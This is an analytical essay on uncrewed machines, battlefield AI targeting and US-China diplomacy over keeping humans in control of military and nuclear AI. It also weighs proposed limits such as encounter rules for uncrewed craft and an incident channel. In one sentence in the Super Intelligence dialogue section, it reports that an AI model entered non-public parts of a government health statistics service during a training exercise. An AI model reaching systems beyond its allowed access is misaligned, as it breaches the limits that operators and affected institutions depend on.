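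Iran's Revolutionary Guards also said they had shot down MQ-9s in June and August. Iranian and Russian state media reported these claims in PressTV's *IRGC downs MQ-9 near Strait of Hormuz* (2026) and Sputnik's *IRGC Claims Shot Down US MQ-9 Drone in Strait of Hormuz* (2026).

### A way out for leaders, or an easier target

Uncrewed machines may make crises safer because leaders who lose one have no deaths to avenge. The best evidence is Trump's explanation in 2019. That December, a rocket attack in Iraq killed an American contractor, and Trump responded with air strikes on an Iranian-backed militia. Days later, after a crowd attacked the American embassy in Baghdad, he ordered the killing of Qassem Soleimani, one of Iran's most powerful generals. The contrast is striking, although the embassy attack means that the contractor's death was not the only difference.

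Turkey also did not retaliate when an American fighter shot down one of its armed drones near US troops in Syria in October 2023. Lieber Institute's *The U.S. Turkish Drone Shootdown Over Syria and the Jus Ad Bellum* considers whether this could have been an armed attack, which would have entitled Turkey to use force in self-defence. Turkey blamed a problem with the procedures for keeping the two forces apart. But the two countries are allies, and Turkey might well have played down the loss of a crewed aircraft too.

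Uncrewed machines may instead invite hostile acts because attacking them seems safe. Liam Collins, a retired American colonel, wrote for the Modern War Institute that Russia would probably have been less reckless towards a crewed aircraft than it was towards the MQ-9. Two of the earlier incidents allow a closer comparison because a crewed target was nearby. China took the glider but left the Bowditch alone, and Iran shot at the RQ-4 but not the P-8. The first comparison is weaker than it looks, since seizing a navy ship would have been a far graver act for many reasons besides its crew.

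Collins overstates his case when he says that Russia had never flown so close to crewed aircraft. In 2017 a Russian aircraft passed 50 feet from an American patrol plane. In September 2022 a Russian fighter released a missile near a British surveillance plane that can carry about 30 people. Britain publicly accepted Moscow's explanation of a technical malfunction. A year later the BBC reported, citing Western defence sources, that the pilot had misunderstood an order and had fired to hit. If that is right, Britain defused a crisis by not disputing a convenient story, even though the plane had a crew aboard. Washington and Moscow did something similar during the Korean War, when both kept quiet about the Soviet pilots.

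Interfering with drones can also lead the country flying them to pull back. CNN reported that the United States moved its drone flights farther from Crimea after the 2023 collision. That July, Russian fighters dropped flares on American drones over Syria and damaged their propellers.

Both effects can occur at once. The cases support the claim that, outside a war, leaders who lose a machine sometimes treat the absence of a crew as a reason to hold back. They can't show whether drones make war more or less likely overall, because nobody publishes how many drone flights pass undisturbed, and there is little record of attacks on crewed aircraft that commanders considered and rejected. The strikes on Iran in 2026 suggest that the absence of casualties does much less to restrain governments that are already fighting.

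### How armies have used AI

The wars in Ukraine and the Middle East provide more direct evidence about AI, but companies have products to sell and armies have reasons to exaggerate or hide what they do. The table separates what users have acknowledged, or what captured equipment shows, from claims that outsiders cannot check.

| Use of AI | Acknowledged or physically documented | Claimed |
|---|---|---|
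| Finding targets, United States | An American official said software helped find targets for more than 85 strikes in Iraq and Syria in February 2024. A senior commander said in March 2026 that US forces were using AI tools to sift data in the war with Iran. | How far the tools changed what US forces struck |
| Finding targets, Israel | In 2023 the army publicly described the Gospel, a system that proposes targets. | Anonymous officers said that another system, Lavender, marked up to 37,000 people in Gaza as suspected militants, and that they sometimes checked a name for 20 seconds. The army disputes this. |
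| Guiding a drone to a target that a person chose | Russian and Ukrainian forces both do this. | Most figures for how often such drones hit |
| Letting a drone choose its target | Ukraine recovered Russian V2U drones with computers able to analyse images on board. | Ukrainian intelligence says the V2U selects targets itself. A Ukrainian maker said in 2023 that its drones had attacked without human oversight. |

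The third kind of drone is designed to overcome jamming. The operator selects a vehicle on a screen, and software tracks its shape in the camera image, so the drone can fly the last few hundred metres after losing its radio link. Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at a Washington research institute, reported in 2025 that such guidance raised the share of drones reaching their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Gains of that size are plausible where jamming is heavy, but the figures do not come from a controlled trial. These drones are not autonomous weapons, because a person chooses the target.

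### Has anyone held back because the enemy did?

No army in these wars is publicly known to have limited its use of AI because its enemy did. In September 2025 Volodymyr Zelensky asked the United Nations for global rules on AI in weapons, but he did not offer to stop Ukraine's own programmes if Russia stopped its own. Each army has hurried to copy what works for the other. Lonergan sees the use of AI in Ukraine and the Middle East as further proof of the advantages it could bring, which gives Washington and Beijing a reason to compete.

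Reciprocity had little chance of working in Gaza. Hamas had no comparable targeting software, so Israel could not have gained matching restraint by giving up its own software.

People still approve most attacks, but there are simpler explanations than a bargain between enemies. One is that the software is not good enough. The American official who described the 2024 strikes also said that, in an exercise, an AI system had often done worse than people at suggesting which weapon to use or what order to attack in. In Ukraine, both armies use many of the same Soviet-designed vehicles, so a drone that chose its own targets might hit its own side, which gives commanders good reason to distrust it whatever the enemy does.

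Both armies also avoid jamming by steering drones through a long fibre-optic cable, which needs no AI and keeps the pilot in control to the end. A person makes the decision in these cases because the cheaper technology happens to require one.

Other limits come from a state's own rules or its suppliers. Since 2012 a Pentagon directive has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", regardless of an enemy's conduct. In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic refused to let the Pentagon use its models in fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply-chain risk. A supplier's refusal can restrain an army only until the army finds another supplier.

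If these explanations are right, the limits will weaken as the software improves and gets cheaper. If an army were instead keeping a reciprocal limit, it should complain when the other side broke it. When Ukraine published its findings on the V2U, it described a new threat and did not accuse Russia of breaking an understanding.

The two armies could have a private bargain without outsiders knowing, but they would struggle to police it. They collect each other's crashed drones by the thousand, which gives them information that peacetime rivals usually lack. An engineer can identify a drone's processor and sometimes recover its software. However, the wreckage often will not show whether a drone capable of choosing a target was doing so when it crashed or was following an operator's choice.

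## What governments have said to each other about military AI

As far as outsiders know, no army fighting today has limited its use of AI because its enemy did. But since 2023 governments have made many promises about military AI in summit declarations, national policies and readouts (the summaries each side publishes after its leaders meet). Nearly all these promises support some kind of human control, though they differ on what a person has to control. The United States and China have rarely endorsed the same text.

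### Summit declarations and who endorsed them

The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023 and published the final version that November. It is not legally binding and has no means of verifying compliance. Governments that endorse it agree to review new systems for legality, have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses, train operators not to trust software too readily, test each system for its defined purpose, and be able to switch off any system that does not behave as intended.

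The February version also called for human control over every action critical to "informing and executing" a decision to use nuclear weapons. The United States dropped that line before November. By November 2024, 58 governments had endorsed the declaration, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia had not. The declaration has no expiry date and no procedure for leaving, so it presumably remains formally in place, but a government that loses interest can stop mentioning it.

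The Netherlands and South Korea began a separate series of summits on responsible AI in the military domain, and each summit has produced a text.

| Text | Governments endorsing | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call to Action, The Hague, February 2023 | About 60 | Yes | Yes |
| Political Declaration, November 2023 | 58 by November 2024 | Yes | No |
| Blueprint for Action, Seoul, September 2024 | About 60 | Yes | No |
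| Declaration, A Coruña, February 2026 | 35 | No | No |

The text at A Coruña in Spain placed few demands on governments. It affirmed that people are responsible for AI weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, testing, training, and some sharing of information about national oversight. Much of this was already in the American declaration, so the US refusal probably had more to do with joint rules in general than with the contents. Some attendees also blamed strained relations between the United States and its European allies. The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, described the problem as a prisoner's dilemma.

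China's signature in 2023 shows that it is willing to endorse general language, but it stopped signing when the texts became more specific. With negotiators in Geneva also putting off a decision on whether any agreement would be legally binding, the most active diplomacy on military AI is now between Washington and Beijing.

### The 2024 sentence on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, in Lima, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China's summary of the meeting included the same point. The affirmation remains the clearest statement on military AI that both governments have put in writing.

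The commitment to keep humans in control of nuclear weapons began as a unilateral promise that other states could reciprocate. In its 2022 nuclear policy review, the Biden administration promised to keep a person involved in all actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments, and in May 2024 an American official publicly invited China and Russia to do the same. China did so six months later, after resisting most other talks on nuclear weapons. Russia has not publicly joined.

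China matched only part of the American promise. The American wording also covered the steps that inform a decision, such as judging whether a warning of attack is real, while the joint sentence covers only the decision itself. An AI system could therefore filter the radar data, estimate a 97% probability of attack and recommend a response, and both governments would still be complying with the joint sentence as long as a leader gave the order. A leader with a few minutes to decide might have no practical way to question the advice.

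Within that narrow scope, the sentence sets a limit of kind rather than degree, like "no gas". But outsiders can't check whether it is being followed, and the two presidents probably gave up little by agreeing to it, since few leaders want to hand such a decision to anyone or anything else.

American and Chinese officials held a first round of government talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. They did not hold a second before Biden left office.

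### One channel with two names

Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026 brought AI back onto the agenda. The White House fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026), covers aircraft, beef and poultry but does not mention AI, so if the presidents agreed to hold AI talks, Washington did not list that among the results.

In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society argued that the limited release of Mythos, an AI model from Anthropic, had made Beijing worry that American firms might develop powerful hacking tools, deny China access to them and leave Chinese networks exposed. Lee thought this gave China a real incentive to hold talks on misuse, cyberattacks and crisis communication, none of which is a limit on weapons.

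On 20 September the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met Chinese officials in Manhattan and proposed a system for the two countries to alert each other to AI incidents. The two sides kept chip export controls out of the discussion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*. Xi visited Washington days later, and each government issued its own statement on the outcome. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both.

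| | White House | Chinese State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "AI Dialogue" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Purpose of the channel | "SI incidents" | "AI incidents" |

Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence". The White House said that he and Xi had agreed to use it, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese text did not say so. The preference may be only a matter of taste, but most people take superintelligence to mean a system far more capable than any human. An officer deciding whether to report a faulty drone autopilot could reasonably call it an AI incident but not a superintelligence incident.

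The public texts leave out most of what a duty officer would need. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that neither government had said who would staff the channel, which incidents were serious enough to report, or what should happen after an alert. The article cites Christopher LaRoche's warning that without shared criteria a technical event could look like an attack. Bessent described the channel as a way to report serious incidents involving a country's own models. That seems to cover incidents like the one in June 2026, when an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of an Australian government health statistics service during a training exercise. It less obviously covers an uncrewed ship that strays into another country's waters.

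The participants' roles also suggest that weapons were not the main subject. Bessent runs the Treasury, and his counterpart, Vice Premier He Lifeng, is responsible for the economy. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first AI dialogue as part of trade consultations. The armed forces have a separate track, the memorandum on crisis communication that the governments agreed in September to sign. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, described the Chinese statement on both subjects as one page long and light on details.

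It is unclear whether the exchange due in November took place. As of 17 November, neither government had announced a date for it. Bessent had said that the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen that week would advance the dialogue, so either government could count the presidents' conversation there as the exchange. The American phrase "by November" would also have allowed for talks in October.

### What was agreed in Shenzhen

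Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, on the sidelines of a Pacific economic summit. Nine days earlier, Bessent had said in New York that he expected the two sides to share ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that Trump had been reluctant in September to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

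Trump softened his position slightly in Shenzhen. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that he told NBC that he and Xi thought it would be good to have "minimum guardrails", but that "we didn't get into the definition". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in the same talks Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control.

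A day later, Bessent told CNBC that the presidents had reached an agreement about weapons, under which "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He added that SI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions". Later in the interview he said the agreement was that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". All three versions appear in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

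China's published words are more general and don't mention armed forces. According to the Chinese state news agency, cited in *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. Faisal also reported that the two sides had released no joint text on AI, and quoted Trump telling reporters on 20 November that "we're going to do some joint guardrails". Trump was describing something still to be done, although Bessent had spoken that day as if it were already agreed.

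Xi had used much the same language before. The Chinese readout of the September meeting, which Lonergan quotes, included the line "AI must be kept under human control", so the Chinese position may not have changed in Shenzhen. The presidents may well have discussed weapons and agreed in general terms, but the only public evidence of a military understanding is one American official's account of their conversation, given in a television interview.

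### What each wording would forbid

Bessent's three versions would permit very different weapons. The table applies them, and Xi's phrase, to four situations.

| Would the wording allow this? | Humans involved in "any military decisions" | Not autonomous for "major military actions" | No "major military operation" launched without a human | AI "under human control" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI launches a nuclear weapon by itself | No | No | No | No |
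| A general orders a large attack, and drones choose the targets | No, if choosing a target is a decision | Unclear | Yes | Probably, if someone can recall the drones |
| A single drone on patrol picks out a truck and attacks it | No | Yes | Yes | Probably, if someone can recall it |
| An officer approves each target that software proposes, after 20 seconds | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The first version is the strictest, and armed forces would find it hard to obey. Warships carry guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles because a crew would react too slowly. Such a gun in some sense makes a military decision without anyone approving the shot. It would meet the rule only if switching it on counts as being "involved", but by that standard a drone that searches for targets all day would also meet the rule.

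The third version is the loosest. Generals and politicians already order major operations, and no government is likely to let software start a war. The rule would allow autonomous weapons to fight once a person had started the operation.

The second version sets a limit of degree, because it depends on the word "major", which Bessent did not define. One side might count a strike by 200 drones as a single major action and the other as 200 minor ones. It is also unclear whether the reference to SI covers the software that lets a cheap drone recognise a tank, since that software is not very intelligent.

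Xi's phrase covers both civilian and military AI but does not specify any action it would forbid. Control could mean that a commander can call off a machine or must approve every shot.

Compliance is easiest to judge for the loosest version, which requires only that a person order the attack, but Washington and Beijing could both honour that version indefinitely without changing any of their weapons. If hundreds of missiles and drones strike a port, the victim can safely assume that a person ordered the attack. Working out whether a person chose each target is much harder.

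The 2015 promise on commercial hacking was easier to apply because it prohibited a specific act, so American officials could later accuse China of breaking it. Nobody can make a comparable accusation about Shenzhen until the two governments say which sentence they agreed on.

### National policies as signals

A rival that doubts what leaders say can look at the rules they set for their own forces. The main American rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment". It also requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before deployment, although the deputy secretary of defense can waive the reviews for urgent military need.

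The directive does not require a person to approve each attack. A Chinese analyst who read it would conclude that the United States allows itself to build weapons that choose their own targets. This conflicts with the strictest reading of what Bessent described, though not with a reading in which deciding to deploy the weapon counts as being "involved". Revising the directive would be an obvious way for Washington to show it intended the strictest reading.

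The nuclear promise has firmer domestic backing. In December 2024 Congress made it national policy that AI should not weaken the principle requiring a person to act to carry out a president's nuclear orders. A later administration could not drop this policy as quietly as it could drop a line from a meeting readout.

Other American signals point towards fewer limits. A Pentagon AI strategy of January 2026 prioritised speed and called for contracts that let the armed forces use a company's models for any lawful purpose. A month later the Pentagon penalised Anthropic for refusing to allow its models in fully autonomous weapons. The Chinese government could reasonably be unsure which American signals reflect what the United States intends.

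China addresses its position papers mainly to other governments. In a 2021 paper on military AI, which Lonergan quotes, China warned of "the deepening of strategic miscalculation" and damage to strategic stability. It also called for weapons to remain under human control, and it took a similar position in a November 2025 white paper on arms control.

A 2022 Chinese working paper for the Geneva talks was more specific. It divided autonomous weapons into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and gave the unacceptable kind five basic characteristics:

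- it is lethal;
- no person intervenes at any point while it carries out its task;
- nobody can stop it once it has started;
- it kills indiscriminately;
- it learns in ways that go beyond what people expect.

If a weapon must have all five characteristics to be unacceptable, almost no weapons qualify. No commander would want a weapon that nobody could stop, and the laws of war already forbid indiscriminate attacks. A drone that found and killed its own targets would be acceptable if its operator could recall it. In 2018 China had also said it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons but not on developing them.

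China has no public counterpart to Directive 3000.09, so outsiders do not know what its armed forces must do before fielding an autonomous weapon. This matters for a reciprocal limit because the two sides have different ways of checking each other's compliance. American journalists and members of Congress can sometimes find out whether the Pentagon follows its directive, and Chinese analysts can read what they publish. American analysts must rely on procurement notices, military journals and intelligence to learn about Chinese practice.

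Still, both governments accept that some autonomous weapons are legitimate, and both think that a person should be able to stop a weapon that has gone wrong. Either could announce that its own weapons will allow this and invite the other to do the same. This would require little and would help prevent some accidents.

### The nuclear statement with Russia

On 19 November Trump and Xi also met Vladimir Putin, in the first meeting of its kind. In a joint statement the three presidents announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons, and repeated that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) reports that the statement gave no steps for limiting arsenals or managing risks. It lists the statement's other main points as UN reform, oil products and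 criticism of the International Criminal Court, none of which concerns AI.

The gap is striking because the United States and China already had an agreed sentence on human control over nuclear use, and three-way talks were the natural place to ask Russia to accept it. There is good reason to ask Russia, because the Soviet Union built a system, often called Dead Hand, to pass on launch orders if an attack had killed the leadership. Reports differ on how automatic it is. The presidents may have run out of time or thought the point too obvious to repeat, or Putin may have objected.

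The statement that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" has a mixed record. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev first endorsed it jointly in 1985, shortly before the superpowers began deep cuts to their nuclear arsenals. The five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty endorsed it again in January 2022. Russia invaded Ukraine the next month and threatened to use nuclear weapons several times afterwards.

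Trump's comments that morning were more revealing than the statement. He told Fox News that when he asked China to stop its build-up, the Chinese asked whether he would cut 2,000 American weapons in return. He called that "a hard thing" and was not ready to agree to it. No public account of the AI talks describes either side asking the other to give anything up.

### A habit of restraint, or words that cost nothing

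Supporters of the dialogue and channel do not need to show that either restrains anyone yet. Lonergan argues that both should be judged as confidence-building measures, not as arms control. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* that the two governments should make a habit of talking before a crisis occurs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, cited by EconoTimes, suggests beginning with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

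INCSEA supports this argument, since much of its value came from the annual reviews. Contact between presidents has become more frequent. Trump and Xi have met three times in 2026 and expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. Repeating a promise may also make it harder to abandon. China has now supported human control in two readouts, and the United States has done so in several statements, so either government would have to explain the change if it openly gave up that position.

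Sceptics can reply that a promise is informative only if insincere governments are less likely to make it than sincere ones. Suppose the United States thinks there is a 50% chance that China means to keep AI weapons under close human control. A sincere government would certainly endorse the sentence. If only a third of insincere governments would also endorse it, China's endorsement should raise the US estimate to 75%. If nine in ten would, the estimate should rise only to 53%. A vague sentence that nobody can check, and that forbids nothing either army wants to do, is close to the second case.

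Both governments' conduct fits the sceptical view. In November, three days before the meeting in Shenzhen, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips. Bessent said that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and insisted that the military understanding had nothing to do with this competition. In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, had welcomed the dialogue but said that China wanted the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The UN is a reasonable choice for global rules, but China could also use it as a reason to let the talks with Washington lapse if they became inconvenient.

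The AI talks have not yet been through a bad year in relations between China and the United States. China let the two countries' nuclear arms control talks lapse after a single meeting in November 2023, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan, and it has refused military calls when relations were poor. Because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade consultations, it might end if the trade truce does. The truce was due to expire in January 2027, but the presidents have agreed to maintain it. A forum that both finance ministries value might also survive a dispute between the two militaries.

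The case for a habit is stronger for the dialogue than for the statements about human control, because outsiders can see whether officials meet and, eventually, whether either side reports an incident that embarrasses it. The statement about nuclear weapons is worth keeping because it is clear and both governments have published it. As for Shenzhen, neither government has published a statement about conventional weapons that the other has confirmed, so there is not yet a limit for either to observe.

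## Proposed arrangements for military AI, tested one by one

Researchers and former officers have proposed limits on military AI much more specific than anything Trump and Xi have endorsed. Most could work without a ratified treaty. Whether each limit would hold depends on how clear it is, whether and how soon a rival could detect a breach through its own observation, and whether each side gains from keeping it.

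Kühn and Williams (2024), in *Behavioral Arms Control and East Asia*, group many such ideas under the term "behavioural arms control", meaning informal steps that address risky military actions instead of counting weapons. These steps can cover several kinds of weapon and include countries beyond the great powers. Washington and Beijing could each offer whatever restraint suited it, as Washington and Moscow did in 1991. Kühn and Williams accept that somebody has to decide which behaviour is responsible, and that China may reject American-led rules as serving American interests.

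Behaviour is often easier to observe than capability, but a rival would struggle to see some of the behaviour that proposed rules are meant to discourage, including cyberattacks on nuclear command systems and handing nuclear command decisions to AI without human oversight. A rule about behaviour can therefore be as hard to check as a limit on weapons.

### Encounter rules for uncrewed systems

In CNAS's *AI and International Stability* (2021), Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed an "international autonomous incidents agreement" modelled on INCSEA, a naval agreement that probably reduced dangerous encounters between US and Soviet forces at sea. States would agree on how autonomous ships and aircraft should behave near one another's forces, share some information about deployments in disputed areas, and consult when something went wrong. Rivals could check compliance by watching how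 the machines behave, even though they cannot read the code.

Thomas Shugart's more detailed 2024 version would extend the existing US-China memoranda and the multinational code for naval encounters to uncrewed craft. Crews would get working radio frequencies for reaching these craft, and neither side would blind the craft's navigation sensors or jam their control links. Shugart also wants each side to tell the other when a machine has "gone rogue", meaning that its owner no longer controls it. The civil rules for preventing collisions would also need changes, including those on lights, sound signals and the duties of a ship's master.

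In his report for CNAS, Shugart recommends writing rules only about things a rival can check. A rival can observe a craft's position, movement, lights, markings and radio broadcasts, as well as some weapons. It cannot readily tell whether the craft is autonomous or remotely piloted, when it will open fire, or sometimes even which state owns it.

Two of Horowitz and Scharre's ideas do badly by that standard. One is to mark machines with lights, paint or radio signals that show how autonomous they are. They warn that levels of autonomy are hard to define, and that a signal the rival trusts but misunderstands could be worse than none. A light that means only "nobody aboard" would be more useful, because a lookout with binoculars can often confirm that the machine is uncrewed.

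In a "shoot-second" declaration, a state announces that its autonomous machines will fire only if someone fires at them. If every state kept to this, machines would start a fight only by mistake. But a machine that mistook a flare for gunfire would shoot first while following its instructions, and the rival would have had no way to examine those instructions beforehand.

Horowitz and Scharre also draw on prize law, the old rules for capturing ships in wartime, which governed captains acting on their own far from home. Those rules broke down when submarines could not obey them without surfacing and exposing themselves to attack. A rule that made an uncrewed boat stop whenever a rival challenged it would have a similar weakness, because a stationary boat with no crew is easy to seize.

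China and the United States would both gain from fewer accidental collisions. In 2020 Zhou Bo, a senior colonel in the Chinese military, recommended confidence-building measures between the two countries that would include military AI, citing INCSEA as an example. But China would gain less where it wants encounters to feel dangerous, as it seems to when it intercepts American aircraft at close range.

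### A vessel that does not answer

Suppose a 12-metre American uncrewed boat is heading straight for a Chinese destroyer in the South China Sea. The boat has lost its satellite link, and a software fault stops it from detecting the destroyer. The two are closing at 24 knots.

| Distance (nautical miles) | Time to collision | What the destroyer's crew sees | What the American operators see |
|---|---|---|---|
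| 6 | 15 minutes | A small radar contact on a steady course | The boat's last reported position |
| 4 | 10 minutes | No reply to radio calls | Nothing new, and they cannot hear the calls |
| 2 | 5 minutes | Nobody on deck and no visible weapon | A failed attempt to restore the link |
| 0.5 | 75 seconds | A boat still coming straight at the ship | Nothing new |

The captain has good reason to worry, because Ukraine has sunk Russian warships with uncrewed boats full of explosives.

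A rule combining these proposals would place obligations on both sides. The boat would broadcast its identity and show that it had no crew. After losing its link, it would send a distress signal, slow down and stay at least one nautical mile from other ships. Its operators would send the Chinese navy its last position and say whether it was armed and what it would do next. The destroyer would call on the agreed frequency and would not jam the boat, but its captain could still fire in self-defence.

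The distress signal would prove little, since an attacker could send it too. Turning away is better evidence, because a boat that has turned away is not about to hit the ship. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of every 1,000 such approaches are attacks and 980 are faults. If 95% of the faulty boats turn away at one mile and the attackers never do, 931 boats turn away and 69 keep coming. Of those 69, 20 are attackers, so the chance that a boat still approaching is hostile is 29%, up from 2% before the one-mile point.

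Far fewer captains would then have to decide whether to fire, but those who did would have more reason to fire. The boat in this example cannot detect the destroyer, so it would be one of the 49 harmless boats that keep coming. It could survive only if its operators warned the captain within minutes.

If the captain held fire and the boat narrowly missed, the Chinese navy still could not tell whether someone had ordered the approach and then blamed a fault. The Americans might suspect that Chinese jamming had cut the link. CNAS notes that a state might deliberately provoke an uncrewed system to learn how it reacts. The boat's log could resolve some of these doubts, but handing it over would also show a rival how the boat navigates.

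### Areas closed to armed machines

Horowitz and Scharre suggested that states could keep autonomous systems out of some places, such as demilitarized zones, airliner routes and waters that several countries claim. Shugart's narrower version would allow uncrewed systems into certain types of area only if they were unarmed. He doubts that Washington and Beijing would agree on permanent areas, so under his proposal one or both would announce temporary ones during a crisis.

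A line on a map is clear, but the rule for which machines may cross it is less so. A rival can see missiles under a large drone's wings but not explosives inside a hull, and small craft are easy to miss. A ban on all uncrewed systems would be easier to check than a ban on armed ones, and a ban on autonomous ones would be the hardest to check.

The two sides' interests are a bigger obstacle. The most dangerous areas tend to be disputed, and a state that withdrew its machines from one might seem to be giving up its claim. Horowitz and Scharre's examples also include other countries' exclusive economic zones. Including these zones would suit China, which objects to foreign surveillance in its own zone, much better than it would suit the United States.

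A strip along an existing line of separation is more promising. India and China have agreements that limit weapons near their disputed border. The agreements did not prevent the deadly clashes that began in 2020, but CNAS says they probably reduced the death toll, because the troops generally did not use firearms. Limits on weapons in a small area can therefore help even after fighting breaks out.

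### Nuclear weapons and the people who control them

Horowitz, Scharre and Shugart all propose keeping nuclear weapons off uncrewed vehicles. Horowitz and Scharre would apply this to bombers, submarines and other launch platforms that are meant to return, but not to missiles, bombs or torpedoes. With a crew aboard, a state keeps direct physical control even if the software fails or is hacked.

In 2021 Horowitz and Scharre knew of no state that had deployed such a platform, so most nuclear powers would give up only a future option. Russia may object, because its officials have raised the idea of an uncrewed nuclear bomber and it has developed Poseidon, a nuclear-armed uncrewed underwater vehicle. Moscow could argue that Poseidon is a torpedo and is therefore exempt.

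Shugart would make this the only measure that neither side could suspend, although a rival could rarely detect a breach. An aircraft can look the same whether the bomb inside is nuclear or conventional, and Pentagon policy is not to discuss whether particular ships, submarines or aircraft carry nuclear weapons.

A pledge of human control over nuclear launch would apply beyond individual platforms and rule out any system that could launch automatically. Biden and Xi affirmed the basic principle in 2024. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) notes that governments have fairly easily disavowed algorithms that launch weapons by themselves, but have not made formal commitments against them.

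A serious objection to the pledge is that a state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike might want automatic retaliation. Without it, the state might be more tempted to launch on an uncertain warning. Horowitz and Scharre reply that cheating would do the other parties little harm, since most states would join only if they already kept people in charge. The pledge would therefore be safe to adopt without inspectors, but would also change little.

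A tighter definition of human control could achieve more. AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) describes proposals for the US and Chinese governments that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026. Jiang wants an explicit ban on AI deciding to use nuclear weapons, and a shared definition of "meaningful human control" so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different degrees of autonomy. Lora Saalman, a researcher whom AsiaOne cites, says both countries show signs of using AI more deeply in nuclear-related systems, so a definition that covered AI's warnings and advice would matter most.

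Sisson and Jiang took part in an unofficial dialogue between Brookings and Tsinghua University, which had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) attributes the dialogue's survival to "mutual interest, not mutual trust". Neither government has publicly endorsed the proposals.

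### Human approval of cyberattacks

Sisson argues that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang would forbid AI from autonomously attacking nuclear command systems, and would also protect energy, finance and healthcare. Both worry that a system might malfunction or exceed its instructions, leaving the attacked country only minutes to decide whether its rival had ordered the attack.

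A rival could almost never check compliance. Investigators may find the attacker's code and trace it to a country, often after months, but they cannot tell from the code whether a person approved the operation. "Strategically important" is also a matter of degree, and the two sides would probably set the threshold differently.

A complete ban on attacking nuclear command systems would be clearer, because any attack would break it no matter who or what gave the order. Kühn and Williams come close to this when they suggest discouraging such attacks early in a crisis. But spies break into networks in much the same way as attackers, so a victim who found an intruder might not know whether the ban had been broken. Armed forces may also want to keep the option of attacking these systems.

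Human approval is still worth adopting. No government wants its own software to start a nuclear crisis, so each has a reason to keep people in charge even if its rival does not.

### An incident channel and exchanges on testing

Jiang also proposed a military hotline for AI incidents. One country's defensive software might respond automatically to suspicious activity, and the other country might mistake the response for an attack. A quick message could explain that an operation was accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. The channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to create in September could carry such messages, but the two governments have not published working rules for it.

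Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, quoted by AsiaOne, doubts that Beijing would answer in time, because the top leadership's decision on a response "may take days if not longer". A standard form might help, because a duty officer with advance approval could confirm receipt, identify the machine and say whether its owner still controlled it, without accepting blame.

Governments would probably use the channel selectively. A navy has strong reason to report a runaway ship that its rival is about to see anyway. It has much less reason to report that its software has entered a rival's network unnoticed, and the rival would learn that the navy had failed to report it only by finding the intrusion itself.

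EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the governments also plan to share best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models. According to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026), Bessent said the talks would cover how to assess models before deployment. Neither plan specifically concerns weapons.

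Horowitz and Scharre suggest that states describe how they test military systems without releasing technical details. The United States already promotes legal reviews of new weapons while keeping the individual reviews private. Perry World House adds that much of the technology is commercial, so the standards for testing it are partly public and easier to cite in an agreement.

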